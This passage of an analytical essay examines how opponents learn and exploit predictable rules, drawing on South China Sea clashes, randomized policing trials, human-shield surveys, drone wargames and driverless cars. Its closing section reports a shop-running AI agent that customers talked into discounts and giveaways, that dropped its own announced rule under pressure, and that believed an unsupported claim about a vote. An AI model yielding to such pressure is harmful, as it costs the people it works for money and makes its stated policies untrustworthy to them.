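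Teodoro corrected the account of China's intentions, but the government still didn't invoke the treaty. Its reasons mattered more to an opponent than how it described the incident. Antonio Carpio, a former Supreme Court justice, agreed that there had been no armed attack because nobody used firearms, but he rejected the idea that it was an accident, according to ABS-CBN's *Calling Ayungin incident an accident sends the wrong message*. Another analyst in the same report thought it was an armed attack, but not one that justified calling on the Americans. Anyone in Beijing who followed this debate could have concluded that Manila would tolerate blades, boarding and a maimed sailor as long as nobody fired a gun.

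China may have kept its force just short of killing because Marcos had drawn the line at a death. The timing fits, but there are other explanations. Two days before the clash, a new Chinese regulation took effect that let the coast guard detain foreigners. The missing escorts also made the mission an easier target. And if Chinese officers had planned to exploit Marcos's statement, a brawl with axes on a small boat was a risky way to do it, because a blow that takes off a thumb can easily kill.

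### From the Scarborough collision to the baton

On August 11, 2025, a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a smaller Philippine coast guard vessel at speed near Scarborough Shoal hit a Chinese destroyer that had joined the pursuit. The collision crushed the coast guard ship's bow. The Filipinos filmed it and offered medical help. China's coast guard accused them of intruding but didn't mention the crash.

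The destroyer's part in the chase was unusual, because the navy usually stays behind the coast guard. The accident also shows that Chinese commanders can't control exactly how much harm they do. If the destroyer had hit the Philippine vessel instead, it could have killed several people. Manila would then have had to decide whether deaths in a deliberate chase were caused by a "willful act", and Beijing couldn't have known the answer in advance.

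There was violence again at Second Thomas Shoal on July 20, 2026. According to the Philippine military, eight Chinese coast guard personnel in an inflatable boat approached the Sierra Madre and took pictures. ABC News' *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor* (2026) reports that Filipino sailors in two rubber boats asked them to back away, and the Chinese hit one sailor on the head with a wooden baton. A later report put the number of injured at two.

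China blamed the Filipinos, accusing them of approaching dangerously, ramming the Chinese boat from the front and attacking its crew with oars and long sticks, according to Chen (2026), in *China lodges protest with Philippines after latest Second Thomas Shoal clash*. Filipino sailors filmed the baton blow, and the video supports their account of the injury but doesn't establish who started the fight.

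Marcos had the Chinese ambassador summoned, an uncommon step even after years of clashes (Interaksyon, 2026, *Philippines, China summon each other's envoys over South China Sea incident*). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in Manila for a regional meeting that week, called the clash "escalatory" and said the disputes needed careful management. He also said a US Coast Guard vessel had helped rescue an injured sailor (Chi, 2026, *Rubio cites US Coast Guard role after Ayungin baton attack*).

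The incidents continued despite this. Near Scarborough Shoal on July 23, a Chinese ship fired a water cannon at a Philippine government fisheries vessel and hit it indirectly, according to The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026). The next day, Chinese ships sprayed two fisheries vessels, and one Chinese ship came within seven meters of a Philippine ship, according to CP24's *China forces fire water cannon at Philippine ships in third faceoff* (2026). In August, China issued new rules for the shoal and demanded that the Philippines leave it. Manila rejected the demand, according to Villamente's *Philippines’ DND Rejects China’s Call to Abandon Bajo de Masinloc* (2026).

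On December 5, the Chinese coast guard used a water cannon against the BRP Teresa Magbanua, one of the Philippine coast guard's largest ships, which had gone to challenge a Chinese research vessel. Inquisitr's *Philippines protests after China fires water cannon at BRP Teresa Magbanua* (2026) places the incident more than 100 nautical miles off the northern Philippine town of Burgos, a relatively new area for such clashes and closer to the main islands than earlier ones. China had used the same tactic elsewhere in August 2023. The Philippines filed a diplomatic protest, and the United States condemned China's conduct.

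### Law enforcement, as China sees it

China says it is enforcing its own laws in its own waters. After the December incident, its coast guard said the Philippine ship had deliberately approached a research vessel and ignored repeated warnings. The coast guard then restricted the ship's route and used the water cannon, which it called lawful and professional, according to gCaptain's *China Fires Water Cannon At Philippine Vessel In South China Sea* (2026). The coast guard gave the location as east of Dongsha, an island group that China claims and Taiwan holds, while the Filipinos measured from Burgos.

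If the waters were Chinese, much of this conduct would be ordinary. Coast guards everywhere warn off intruders, and a water cannon is less dangerous than a gun. On this view, staying below the threshold for war is normal policing and need not be explained by a wish to exploit a treaty.

Most of the waters aren't Chinese. In 2016, an international tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China is a party to the convention that set up the tribunal but dismissed the ruling as "null and void". Song-Pehamberger and Klein add that China has never published coordinates for the dashed line on its maps, and that its officials prefer vague phrases such as "sea areas under the jurisdiction" of China to the convention's defined terms. An unclear boundary usually weakens a red line, but it helps China because nobody can show exactly where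 its claim ends.

China's argument is weakest at Second Thomas Shoal, which the tribunal ruled is in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. It is stronger at Scarborough Shoal, because the tribunal didn't decide who owns the rocks there. But even a good claim to the rocks couldn't justify passing seven meters from another ship to enforce it.

### Taiwan's outlying islands and the Senkakus

Taiwan has the same problem with ships that it had with the drones over Kinmen, because it doesn't want to shoot first. China responded to a fatal incident involving a Chinese speedboat near Kinmen in February 2024 by sending more coast guard patrols into the waters around the islands. *China's Gray Zone Fleet is Undermining Taiwan's Control at Sea* (Attrill, 2026) describes how China presents these patrols as routine policing, with inspections and boardings. If Taiwan leaves the patrols alone, they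 gradually become routine. They were spread more evenly over the year in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests steady pressure more than a reaction to particular events.

Farther north, sand dredgers and fishing boats have gathered around the Matsu islands, sometimes by the hundred, and overwhelmed Taiwan's patrols. Two internet cables to Matsu broke within days of each other in early 2023, leaving residents with very poor connections for weeks. Ships sometimes break cables by accident, so a navy can hardly respond with force, but a court can punish deliberate damage. In 2025, Taiwan detained the cargo ship Hong Tai 58 and prosecuted its captain for deliberately damaging another cable. The prosecution doesn't prove that Beijing gave the order, but it gives other captains reason to fear prison if they do the same.

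Japan governs the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu. Chinese coast guard ships now sail near them on most days of the year, and Japan's coast guard follows them. Japan's treaty with the United States covers armed attacks on territory "under the administration of Japan". The patrols aren't armed attacks, but they may weaken the claim that Japan alone administers the area, so China could erode a condition for American help without launching an attack that the treaty covers.

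Fishing boats are a harder problem for Japan. Katsuya Yamamoto, a Japanese navy captain who contributed to the book that Rahman reviews, writes that if a boat shows no sign of militia activity, a crew can't quickly tell whether it is an ordinary fishing boat. A Japanese captain who treats a fisherman as a militia member gives China a grievance. If the captain makes the opposite mistake, Japan may lose control of the waters around an island.

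### What the responses have achieved

The Philippines has made publicity its main response. Its crews film encounters and its government releases the videos, while outside groups such as SeaLight, which published the catalog of 18 tactics, explain what the footage shows. Publicity works best against deniable tactics, because video can show that a supposed fisherman is wearing a uniform. It works less well against China's coast guard, which announces its use of water cannons and calls it lawful.

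Chinese ships have repeatedly used water cannon since the filming began, so publicity hasn't stopped them. It may still have prevented something worse, and it has probably helped the Philippines win support abroad. A fair test would compare the number of violent encounters per Philippine mission before and after the government began releasing videos. A simple count of incidents would be misleading, because Manila may also have sent more missions and reported a larger share of incidents.

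The effect of publicity also depends on what the government says about its own footage. SeaLight's *This Was No "Accident"* harshly criticizes Bersamin's description of the incident as a "misunderstanding or accident", comparing it to a victim of domestic violence making excuses for her injuries. The criticism is fair, because a video can't embarrass China much if a senior Philippine official has explained it away.

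Widening the treaty's stated scope closed some gaps. Before 2019, a Chinese planner could reasonably have wondered whether the treaty applied in the South China Sea. Now he knows that sinking a Philippine coast guard ship with gunfire would probably bring in the United States. But the statements don't clarify how the treaty applies to batons and water cannon, because they list protected ships and places without defining "armed attack." Altman and Miller found the same weakness in red lines that are clear but cover too little.

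In January 2019, the head of the US Navy, Admiral John Richardson, reportedly warned his Chinese counterpart that American forces would treat China's coast guard and militia no differently from its navy. Richardson also called for enforcing the rules of safe navigation on those vessels, according to Zhou, in *US shift on South China Sea ‘grey zone’ aggression signals stronger response*. The warning removes the advantage of looking like a civilian, at least against American ships, but most of the incidents involve Philippine, Vietnamese or Taiwanese ships. And the United States probably wouldn't fire even on a navy destroyer for spraying a fisheries vessel with water.

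A government can also keep an opponent guessing by using a vague threshold, such as "armed attack". But after every incident the government has to say publicly whether the opponent crossed it, and he learns a little more from each "no". Before June 2024, a Chinese officer might have worried that stabbing holes in navy boats and seizing rifles would count as an armed attack, but by the end of the month he knew that it hadn't.

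The Philippine government could have revealed less by condemning the attack, saying it was consulting its ally, and declining to classify the clash. Officials had reasons to be more open. The public wanted to know whether the country was going to war, and Vera Files, a Filipino fact-checking group, was already correcting a video that claimed it was. But officials could have answered that question without mentioning the ax.

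### Does China steer by the thresholds?

Chinese officials almost certainly know where the public thresholds are, because the treaty is published, Marcos spoke at an open conference, and Bersamin explained his reasoning at a press briefing. They also seem to care how others classify a clash. After the fight in June 2024, China's foreign ministry insisted that its coast guard had taken "no direct measures" against Filipino personnel, according to *China's actions in Ayungin Shoal not an armed attack*. The coast guard had boarded their boats with knives, so the description is strange, but it makes sense if the government wants to keep the words "armed attack" out of the discussion.

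It is less certain that these thresholds explain why Chinese crews don't shoot. No Chinese order telling crews to stay below the treaty's threshold is public, so the evidence is mostly the restraint itself. The crews have guns available but use water, hulls and sticks, and analysts infer that they are avoiding anything that would count as an armed attack. Michael Mazarr, another contributor to the book, defines a gray-zone campaign partly by its avoidance of escalation thresholds, which makes the inference look safer than it is. Rahman also cautions that the authority of Chinese writings in this field is often unclear.

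Vietnam, unlike the Philippines, has no defense treaty with the United States. If the American treaty were the main reason for China's restraint toward the Filipinos, Chinese crews should be rougher with the Vietnamese. In 2014, they rammed Vietnamese ships repeatedly but didn't sink them with gunfire, which is about how they have treated the Filipinos. In 1988, the Chinese navy shot dead dozens of Vietnamese sailors at a reef in the Spratly Islands. Vietnam had no American treaty in either year, so something else must have made China more careful. China may have come to fear a wider war or damage to its trade, or it may have found that it could get what it wanted without shooting.

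Marcos's statement about a Filipino's death hardly helps to decide the matter. The Chinese coast guard hasn't killed a Filipino in any of the clashes described here since he made it, but it didn't kill any in the blocking and water cannon incidents of 2023 either. It wasn't close to crossing that threshold before his statement, so we can learn little from the fact that it hasn't crossed it since.

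The choice of victims is more informative. The treaty names the Philippine armed forces and public vessels but not private fishing boats. If Chinese crews were choosing targets based on that list, they should be roughest with fishermen and gentlest with the navy. Yet two of the most violent clashes, in June 2024 and July 2026, were with navy sailors. Manila films its own personnel more often than fishermen, so the record may exaggerate this pattern. Still, it suggests that if Chinese crews are taking the treaty into account, they pay attention to what kind of force they use, not whom they use it on. The kind of force is also the part of the threshold that Philippine officials explained most clearly in June 2024, when they mentioned the knives and the ax.

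## Controlled experiments on predictable enforcement, human shields and escalation

The records from the South China Sea can't show what Chinese crews would have done under a different treaty. An experiment can answer that kind of question because the researcher changes one thing at random and keeps the rest the same. No army seems to have assigned its rules of engagement at random, so the available experiments test separately whether people learn a rule, whether they exploit it, and how the defender responds.

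### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, tested whether drivers learn where the police are and go around them. They worked with the police in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief first ranked the three best spots for catching drunk drivers. The researchers randomly assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the best spot, on the best day of the week, and 72 to move their checkpoints among all three spots on random days. Another 76 stations held no extra checkpoints. The police ran one to three checkpoints a week, from 7 to 10 p.m., for one to three months.

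Rotating checkpoints cut nighttime accidents by 35 percent and nighttime deaths by 36 percent during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. Fixed checkpoints had no clear effect on either. The paper's abstract gives reductions of 17 and 25 percent for rotating checkpoints, but in the main text those figures are for both kinds combined. The evidence is fairly solid for accidents but weaker for deaths, where the difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints could be due to chance.

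Drivers evidently learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Police at a fixed checkpoint caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers with each passing week, and the average catch across the trial was only about 1.3. The catch at rotating checkpoints hardly fell. Accidents did not fall as they should have if drivers near the fixed checkpoints had stopped driving drunk, so many of them had probably just changed roads. Drivers cannot change roads in Lazear's model, which implies that police should announce checkpoint locations when patrols are few.

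Some drivers also avoided roads that nobody had checked. When the campaign ended, the police held one last checkpoint at the second-best spot in each area. In areas where all the earlier checkpoints had been at the best spot, the police caught about a third fewer drunk drivers at this last checkpoint than in areas without a campaign, although the estimate is rough. Banerjee and colleagues think that drivers who met the police on the main road suspected the police were on the second road too. In their model, drivers expected few checks on the third road, tried it, met nobody and kept using it.

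The trial tests whether people learn a pattern of enforcement and exploit it, but it doesn't isolate predictability. Rotating checkpoints were harder to predict and also covered three roads instead of one. A group of stations that checked the first road every Monday, the second every Wednesday and the third every Friday would have separated the effect of unpredictability from the effect of covering more roads. Banerjee (2017) registered the trial almost six years after the fieldwork, so the registry entry can't show which comparisons the team had planned.

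Banerjee and colleagues used the results to simulate other campaigns, each with 20 checkpoints over 120 days. For drivers who had never seen such a crackdown, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days, put 12 of the 20 on the two less popular roads, and cut drunk driving by 67 percent. Announcing the start of the campaign raised the reduction to 72 percent. For drivers who knew from long experience how the police operate, the best plan was a 20-day burst with 90 percent of the checkpoints on the main road, which cut drunk driving by 97 percent.

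These percentages come from a model whose most important number, how much drivers dread meeting the police, is very uncertain. The reason for putting the remaining 10 percent of checkpoints on the other two roads is more useful. Without them, experienced drivers would know those roads were completely safe and would move there at once. North Vietnam's truck drivers had that kind of certainty about their safety inside the circles around Hanoi.

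### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In 2015 the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, let researchers decide when its inspectors would visit outdoor markets. The fine for selling hake was $200, about two weeks' earnings for a typical seller, and the inspectors also confiscated the fish.

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomized inspection visits among 106 circuits, which are groups of sellers who move together from market to market during the week. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at 9 a.m., and 44 on days that varied at random. The other 23 got no visits under the program. Meanwhile, trained surveyors posing as shoppers tried to buy hake on about 900 visits to stalls.

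Compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor a public information campaign, unpredictable inspections cut by 19 percentage points the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake. Predictable inspections cut it by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Unlike the Indian trial, this one varied the schedule while holding the number of visits constant, so it is better evidence that predictability itself matters.

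The shoppers also saw how sellers adapted. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind their price board and brought it out when a customer asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have caught it legally in August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but sellers had learned that inspectors were lenient about it. Many admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or "freezing" it. In uninspected markets more than 10 kilometers from any inspected one, no seller did either. This was exploitation because the sellers changed their behavior in response to the inspections. A seller who had always kept fish in a cooler would benefit from an inspector not looking there, but would not be exploiting the rule. The sellers exploited the rule that inspectors applied in practice, which is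 also the only kind of rule the Taliban could learn from what soldiers did.

Hiding also made the inspections look more successful than they were. Inspections alone reduced open sales of fresh hake by 18 points. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also counted hidden and "frozen" fish, the estimated reduction fell to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. An army that judges a rule by how many armed men its patrols see could likewise overestimate the rule's effect.

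More frequent inspections may even have been less effective. Weekly visits cut sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7, perhaps because sellers also learned from each visit what inspectors overlooked. But the difference could easily be chance, and the team hadn't registered its tests of learning in advance. The idea is still worth testing on patrols, since people waiting at a roadblock can watch how soldiers search those ahead of them.

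### From drivers and shopkeepers to armed opponents

In both trials, the people the authorities wanted to stop already knew the law. The trials varied when or where officials enforced it, so like Lazear's model, they support moving roadblocks around but not hiding the rule itself. The leniency about frozen fish was the closest thing to a secret threshold in either trial, and sellers discovered it within a month.

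Armed groups probably learn at least as fast as fish sellers, since they have more at stake, can post lookouts and can pass on what they see. Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that news of a checkpoint spread quickly among Indian drivers, who mostly seem to have learned from their own encounters. Chilean fish sellers work side by side and know people in other markets, and some in uninspected markets near inspected ones also began hiding or freezing hake. An insurgent group is more like the sellers than the drivers. One difference is that a seller who misjudges an inspector can pay the fine and try something else the next day, but a fighter may die after misjudging a sentry, and then only comrades who were watching can learn from the mistake.

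The reductions in accidents and sales are less likely to carry over to determined attackers, who won't give up the forbidden activity. Many people in these trials could give it up simply by staying home or selling another fish.

The trials were also short, while standing rules of engagement can last for years. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model predicts that the advantage of less frequent inspections disappears in the long run, because sellers eventually learn all the tricks even when inspections are less frequent.

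### How many deaths are too many?

An opponent who exploits the proportionality rule needs to guess how many civilians at risk will deter an attack. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how consistently people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the study surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers, and members of the public. It examined whether people in each group agreed with one another, responded to the facts that should matter, and resisted bias.

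Experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, but laypeople did not. However, the experts disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths were acceptable. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this disagreement "casts serious doubt" on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

This study tests how predictable the defender's response is. Suppose five commanders would accept at most 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 civilian deaths, respectively, to destroy the same rocket launcher (these numbers are invented). A defender who surrounds it with 15 civilians stops three commanders but not the other two, and he doesn't know which one he faces. If headquarters replaces their judgment with a fixed limit of 10, any defender who learns the limit can protect the launcher every time with 11 civilians.

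Because the rule is vague, an adversary who uses human shields can't be sure they will prevent an attack. The vagueness also means that whether a family lives may depend on which officer is on duty, which is a good reason for armies to set a numerical threshold. However, the experts answered questions on paper, without a headquarters or colleagues to consult. Officers in the same unit, with the same training and legal adviser, may agree more than professors from 11 countries do, and an opponent who fights that unit for a year could learn its habits.

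### Whom people blame

Experiments that randomly vary whether the victims of a strike were human shields are hard to find. The closest study is *How Do Civilians Attribute Blame for State Indiscriminate Violence?*, which analyzes a survey in Ukraine after the heavy fighting there in 2014. Anna Pechenkina, one of its authors, described the survey for Good Authority. In it, 2,022 people were asked about a destroyed apartment building in Slovyansk, a city in the eastern province of Donetsk. They could answer that the government commits a crime by targeting a residential area even if rebels had fired from it, or that one should consider whether rebels had done so before blaming the army.

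About 7 percent of the respondents had experienced bombing in the previous year. They were 50 percentage points more likely than the others to call the attack a crime regardless. Among residents of Donetsk province, who all lived near the war, the gap was 20 points.

People were not bombed at random, so some of this gap may reflect earlier differences. People in the war zone were more likely to speak Russian and may have distrusted the government before the shelling. The study adjusted for language and ethnicity, but 7 percent of the sample is only about 140 people. The 20-point gap is the more believable of the two because it comes from comparing neighbors.

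If the finding is right, a group that fires from apartment buildings can expect the residents to blame the army when it fires back. This fits the fall in tips after government forces killed civilians in Iraq. But people in safe parts of the country are more willing to excuse the army, so Pechenkina suggests that a government may choose to shell residential areas as long as its own supporters don't live there.

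*How Do Civilians Assign Blame and Praise amidst Civil Conflict?* (Pechenkina and Argo, 2019) used experiments to study how Palestinians judge Israeli riot control. Respondents held Israeli forces more responsible when the outcome was bad. This suggests that people give little benefit of the doubt to an army that uses force against them, though riot control is very different from an air strike on a target protected by human shields.

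Researchers have also tested whether the attacking side's public would accept civilian deaths. In a 2015 experiment, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical U.S. strike on a building where 20 Taliban leaders were meeting. Bombing the building would kill the leaders and 40 civilians who knew nothing about the meeting, while holding back would let the leaders escape. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror*, 66 percent approved of the strike when the civilians were Afghan, 50 percent when they were Indian and 36 percent when they were American.

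The experiment measures how well different people would work as shields against an army that worries about American opinion, although the civilians in it weren't human shields in the legal sense. Foreigners would work much better than locals, which may be why Iraq's government wanted foreign pacifists at its refineries in 2003.

Inkstick reports that the political scientist Stephen Roblin ran six survey experiments on support for using force. Support fell when he described civilian deaths as foreseeable rather than accidental, and fell further when he described them as intentional. A commander who bombs a house without knowing that a family is inside can call their deaths an accident. If fighters make sure he knows about the family, he can only call the deaths foreseeable, so the fighters gain from lower support for using force even if he bombs the house anyway.

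These surveys all measure how people respond to a strike, and none shows that any armed group chose its position with public opinion in mind. Humphreys (2026) notes in *Human shields*, a formal model, that fighters may mingle with civilians for camouflage, because they trust the enemy to hold back, or to expose how little the enemy values civilian lives. Surveys of the public can't tell these motives apart. Respondents also risk nothing by approving or condemning a strike, while a commander may lose soldiers or face a court.

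### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone in its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian bomber the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used such cases to motivate an experiment on whether having a crew aboard changes the response.

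He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighboring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

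All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike regardless, those three would all have been assigned to the crewed games by chance one time in 35. The teams' discussions showed a similar difference. An Army officer on a drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and joked about where to bury the survivors. "The gloves are off," said an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew.

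The drone teams proposed responding to the attack with diplomatic protests, sanctions, a show of force and fighter escorts for later flights, and one team threatened to strike if it happened again. Several players worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

The crew always died in these games, so the results can't show whether the players were reacting to the deaths or to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's separate survey of 158 American officers varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

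The games test how the defender, meaning the side that lost the aircraft, responds. The defender's restraint helps explain why Taiwan and NATO could shoot down drones at little risk, and why their opponents might prefer to probe with expendable machines. An opponent that expects only a protest can also exploit this restraint by shooting down surveillance drones until its rival can no longer see what it is doing. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another wargame, players were more willing to attack a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely. This is experimental evidence of exploitation by people with a stake in military decisions, though only in a game.

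The players had no fixed rule to follow, so the games show how American officers tend to respond when they must decide for themselves. Politicians and foreign officers might respond differently, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raised the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would react to the same losses. Each game also included only one shootdown. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount, especially for a country with few drones, so an opponent who keeps shooting them down may provoke a stronger response than a single loss would.

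## AI systems in use: people and other agents exploiting rules they can guess

Every car in a driverless fleet can run the same software, whereas two sentries may apply the same order differently. Thousands of people also meet those cars every day, so the cars' rules should be easier to learn than an army's. Customers of a shop run by an AI agent can learn its rules even more easily, by asking for a discount and seeing what happens.

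### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze how pedestrians would treat cars that always yield. It models a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian and the car each get through sooner if the other waits.

The table shows the game with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the driver's. A payoff of 1 means getting through without delay.

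| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Once a pedestrian is in the road, a driver who is paying attention will stop, because stopping is worth 0 to the driver and not stopping is worth −100. Pedestrians usually wait anyway, since the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. Suppose one driver in 100 fails to stop. Stepping out is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, to the pedestrian, while waiting is worth 0. If the car is driverless and certain to stop, stepping out is worth 1, so the pedestrian goes first every time.

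Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an earlier summary of the argument, describes a hypothetical Manhattan in 2050, gridlocked by pedestrians who cross wherever they like. It adds that a good way to win at chicken is to act like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, and that a driverless car can't do this. Driverless cars might also cut in front of each other, since each could count on the other to brake. Cities could respond by fencing off the sidewalks and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

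The prediction depends on pedestrians recognizing driverless cars, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. With the payoffs above, stepping out is worth the risk only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about one in 1,000. Pedestrians who couldn't tell the cars apart would therefore keep waiting until roughly 90 percent of the traffic was driverless, while those who could would be able to exploit the first driverless car on the road.

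Millard-Ball hadn't tried stepping in front of a driverless car himself. He told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that he wanted to "but always see them a bit too late".

### Twenty-seven pedestrians and one slow car

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 volunteers each cross the path of a real self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian got closer, but there was always some chance that it would keep going at full speed. This is a version of Schelling's random booby trap, meant to stop pedestrians from assuming the car will give way.

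The pedestrians got through first in 57 percent of the contested moments. This percentage is a poor measure of their boldness, because the experimenters kept the contests even by starting the car closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss. The risks the pedestrians took are a better measure, and their behavior best fitted a model in which a collision is only as bad for the pedestrian as a three-second delay.

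The volunteers' behavior understates how much people care about avoiding being hit by a car, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second and they had read that a safety operator on board would stop it if they were in danger. The operator had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. All the volunteers involved in those stops said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one.

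These volunteers knew a rule and changed their behavior because of it. They were testing the rule more than exploiting it, though, since a crossing that ended in an emergency stop counted as a failure. The trial also had no comparison group facing a car that always yielded, so it can't show whether people were more careful because the car sometimes didn't yield.

A company could hardly use such refusals on a public street if some ended in collisions. Soni and Fox suggest that a car might not need to threaten a collision, because people also dislike having a vehicle come uncomfortably close. Frequent minor discomfort, rather than a rare collision, could then give people a reason to let the car go first.

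### Cones, stop signs and lane changes

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco who objected to driverless taxis stopped some of them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Halting when something unexpected blocks the car's view is a sensible rule, and the protesters evidently knew the cars would do this, because they repeated the tactic. They also relied on there being no driver to climb out and remove the cone, so the car had to wait for someone else to do it.

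Unlike the protesters, who wanted the cars to stop and people to notice, Millard-Ball's pedestrians only want to cross the road, and the cars' caution saves them time. The clearest real example of that kind of exploitation comes from Rojas, an Austin driver quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*. Rojas loves to see a taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, at a stop sign, and goes first even when it is the Waymo's turn, "'Cause I know that automatic car is gonna stop".

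Rojas names the rule she exploits, says that she acts on it, and says that she would otherwise have waited her turn. That evidence was missing for North Vietnam's truck drivers and the Taliban. Rojas is only one driver, and people may exaggerate their boldness to a reporter or on social media. But she did not need leaked Waymo software to work out the rule, because she had watched the cars wait at stop signs.

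Robotaxi passengers have noticed similar behavior. One rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that the car doesn't dare to compete for a lane and that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". Another described hard braking in Wuhan, China, whenever other cars changed lanes or overtook, and said that drivers there don't necessarily yield to anybody. If these drivers cut off human drivers just as often, they benefit from the robotaxi's caution without exploiting it. Researchers could test this by counting how often drivers cut in front of robotaxis and of ordinary taxis on the same roads.

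### Waymo's more assertive cars

By 2025, Waymo had made its cars less timid. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. In December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described cars that started quickly at intersections and crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told Bindley the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive".

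Ludwick said that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in busy San Francisco. Those reasons would apply even without people like Rojas, because a car that sits behind a double-parked truck for several minutes blocks the street whether or not anyone is taking advantage of it. One regular passenger had been stuck this way and had avoided taking Waymos downtown, but she was happy to take them there after the change.

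Waymo's more assertive driving style has drawbacks. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. Another Waymo startled a man by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Waymo reported 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but that figure covers all of its driving, so it can't be used to tell whether the more assertive cars are as safe as the timid ones were.

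It is also unclear whether people now take advantage of the cars less. The update changed how long a car hesitates and how closely it passes, but presumably not whether it brakes for somebody directly in its path, which is what Rojas relies on. A driver who believes that a Waymo will always stop can still go first, though she may have to act faster.

Waymo's cars record the traffic around them with their sensors, so the company could measure this by comparing how often other drivers take a Waymo's turn at stop signs before and after a software update. Updating some cities before others would be a better test than updating a random half of the cars in one city, because the cars all look alike and other drivers would respond to the reputation of the whole fleet.

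### A shopkeeper who couldn't say no

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack to customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

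One employee asked why the shop offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. The agent called this a good point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Customers could learn from this that the agent would abandon even a rule it had announced if they kept asking.

The agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But customers found that it would give up money, and they kept asking it to.

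A follow-up report in December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes what Anthropic changed. The company switched to newer models, showed the agent what each item had cost, and told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, the number of free items halved, and weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

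Those numbers make the new chief executive look stricter than it was. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both cost the shop the full price of the item, while a discount costs only part of it, so counting discounts alone would overestimate the improvement. Anthropic gives more credit to the required price checks and suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive.

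Customers also tired of pressing for discounts, partly because they had moved on to other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the agent ended up announcing that an employee had won the job of chief executive. Discounts therefore fell both because the agent became firmer and because customers lost interest, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

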